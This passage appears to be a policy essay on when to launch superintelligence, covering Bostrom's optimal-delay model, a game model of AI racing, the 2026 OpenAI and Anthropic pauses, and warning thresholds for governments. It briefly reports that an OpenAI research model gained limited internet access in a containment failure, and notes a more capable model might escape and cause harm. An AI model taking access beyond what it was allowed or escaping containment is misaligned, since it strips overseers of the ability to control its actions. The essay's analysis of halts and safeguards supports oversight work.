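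In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it they have 1,400 years, because their chance of dying in any year stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, but most people who want to slow down would prefer to launch later and more safely. Bostrom then lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

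| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Delays are longest when progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, people soon have most of the benefit, and if it is close to zero, there is usually little point in waiting.

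Discounting strengthens the case for waiting, although it weakened the case for most of the safety measures considered earlier. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the centuries of extra life count for much less, while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5 percent of people die annually. The actual rate is roughly 0.75 percent, or about 62 million deaths a year (170,000 a day), because most deaths come later in life. Suppose the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year, so that waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the model, about 2.5 percent of people would die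 during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is also about 2 points and the choice is close. At the actual death rate, the loss is about 0.6 points, and waiting is clearly better.

Bostrom's paper often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before wide use, because researchers should learn fastest once they can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. The paper also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. These tests are better at identifying an extremely risky system than at distinguishing moderate levels of risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a few tests barely help to distinguish them. Even so, basing the launch date on test results works better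 than fixing it in advance, provided that people are willing to act on the results.

The best length of delay differs from person to person. Bostrom expects people who are old or ill to prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, but not all of them do. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *full speed ahead*, discusses the prospect that AI will kill him before he turns 65 and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent.

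### When rivals don't wait

A company or country that waits may find that a competitor has gone ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who can each deploy a very powerful AI. Let V be the value of the prize, S the loser's share of it, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the damage to each side if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying. The payoffs are

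first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels when a player subtracts one from the other. The size of the damage therefore doesn't affect whether it is better to be first or second.

Suppose π is 80 percent, D is 1,000, I is 10 and the loser gets nothing. Being first is better than being second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. With a prize of 100, the first to deploy expects to lose 130 and the second expects to lose 200, so each side rushes to deploy first despite expecting a loss. If D doubles, the prize must exceed 512.5 for deploying to have a positive expected value, but being first is still better than being second for any prize above 12.5.

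The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you don't. If each side were sure the other would wait, it would wait too, because deploying would lose 130 and waiting would lose nothing. This makes agreements that both sides can verify much more valuable than appeals to how terrible the catastrophe would be. Sharing the prize would also help. In this example, neither side would deploy at a loss if the winner had to hand over about 49 percent of it.

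Tan also expects the race to continue after smaller disasters, so an accident may not serve as the signpost some people hope for. For example, if an accident halves both sides' confidence in safety from 80 to 40 percent, the prize at which they start to rush rises only from 12.5 to 25.

AI companies do sometimes hold back, so the real race is less extreme than the one in the model. But they are clearly under pressure to race. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for companies to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea because he feared losing ground to China.

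### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This response is prepared in advance and can be used almost immediately. But the warning sign was an actual failure of containment, and a more capable model might do serious harm the first time it escapes.

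Anthropic acted before any particular incident. The Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, reports that the company put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said it would continue if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

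In a December response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. But the estimate covers only timing. Six weeks of security work could make the model harder to steal, even if equally dangerous models arrive at nearly the same time.

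Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing in October, before it presented the delay to the public as a safety measure. None of this shows that the delay was fake, and the article accepts that something did move. But a government can't base an adaptive plan on a signpost that only the company can check.

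### Would the warning come in time?

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and had also said that the company's August risk report understated the speed-up.

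Waiting until acceleration is observed could easily leave too little time to act. Suppose the takeoff lasts 18 months and a signpost appears halfway through, with nine months left. If measuring the change takes three months and agreeing on what it means takes another three, officials have three months left to act. If progress doubles in speed when the signpost appears, the rest of the takeoff lasts four and a half months and ends before officials agree on what the change means. In Gan's scenario, the safety research alone takes about 17 months of all-out effort.

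A threshold based on expectations gives people more time, but it brings back the argument about forecasts that signposts were supposed to avoid. It also causes more false alarms. Suppose an early signpost always gives a timely warning when the danger is high, but sometimes triggers the heavy restriction, at a cost of 25, when the danger is low. The prepared response then has the lowest expected cost for the worried expert only if false alarms occur in fewer than about 7 percent of low-danger futures. For the relaxed expert, the limit is about 2 percent.

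People may also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm that one has been crossed. They want governments to be able to verify and enforce developers' commitments, and to know well beforehand who will act and with what authority. Britain's national risk assessment is a poor starting point for this because it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

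Different parts of a response therefore need different signposts. Inspectors, legal powers and secure data centres take a long time to put in place, so a government that waits until it observes acceleration will probably get them too late. Because they cost fairly little, it should start on them now, or at the first credible forecast. An order to halt a training run takes effect in seconds but could cost a great deal if it lasts. Officials can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before ordering a halt, as long as they expect to get it while a halt would still help.
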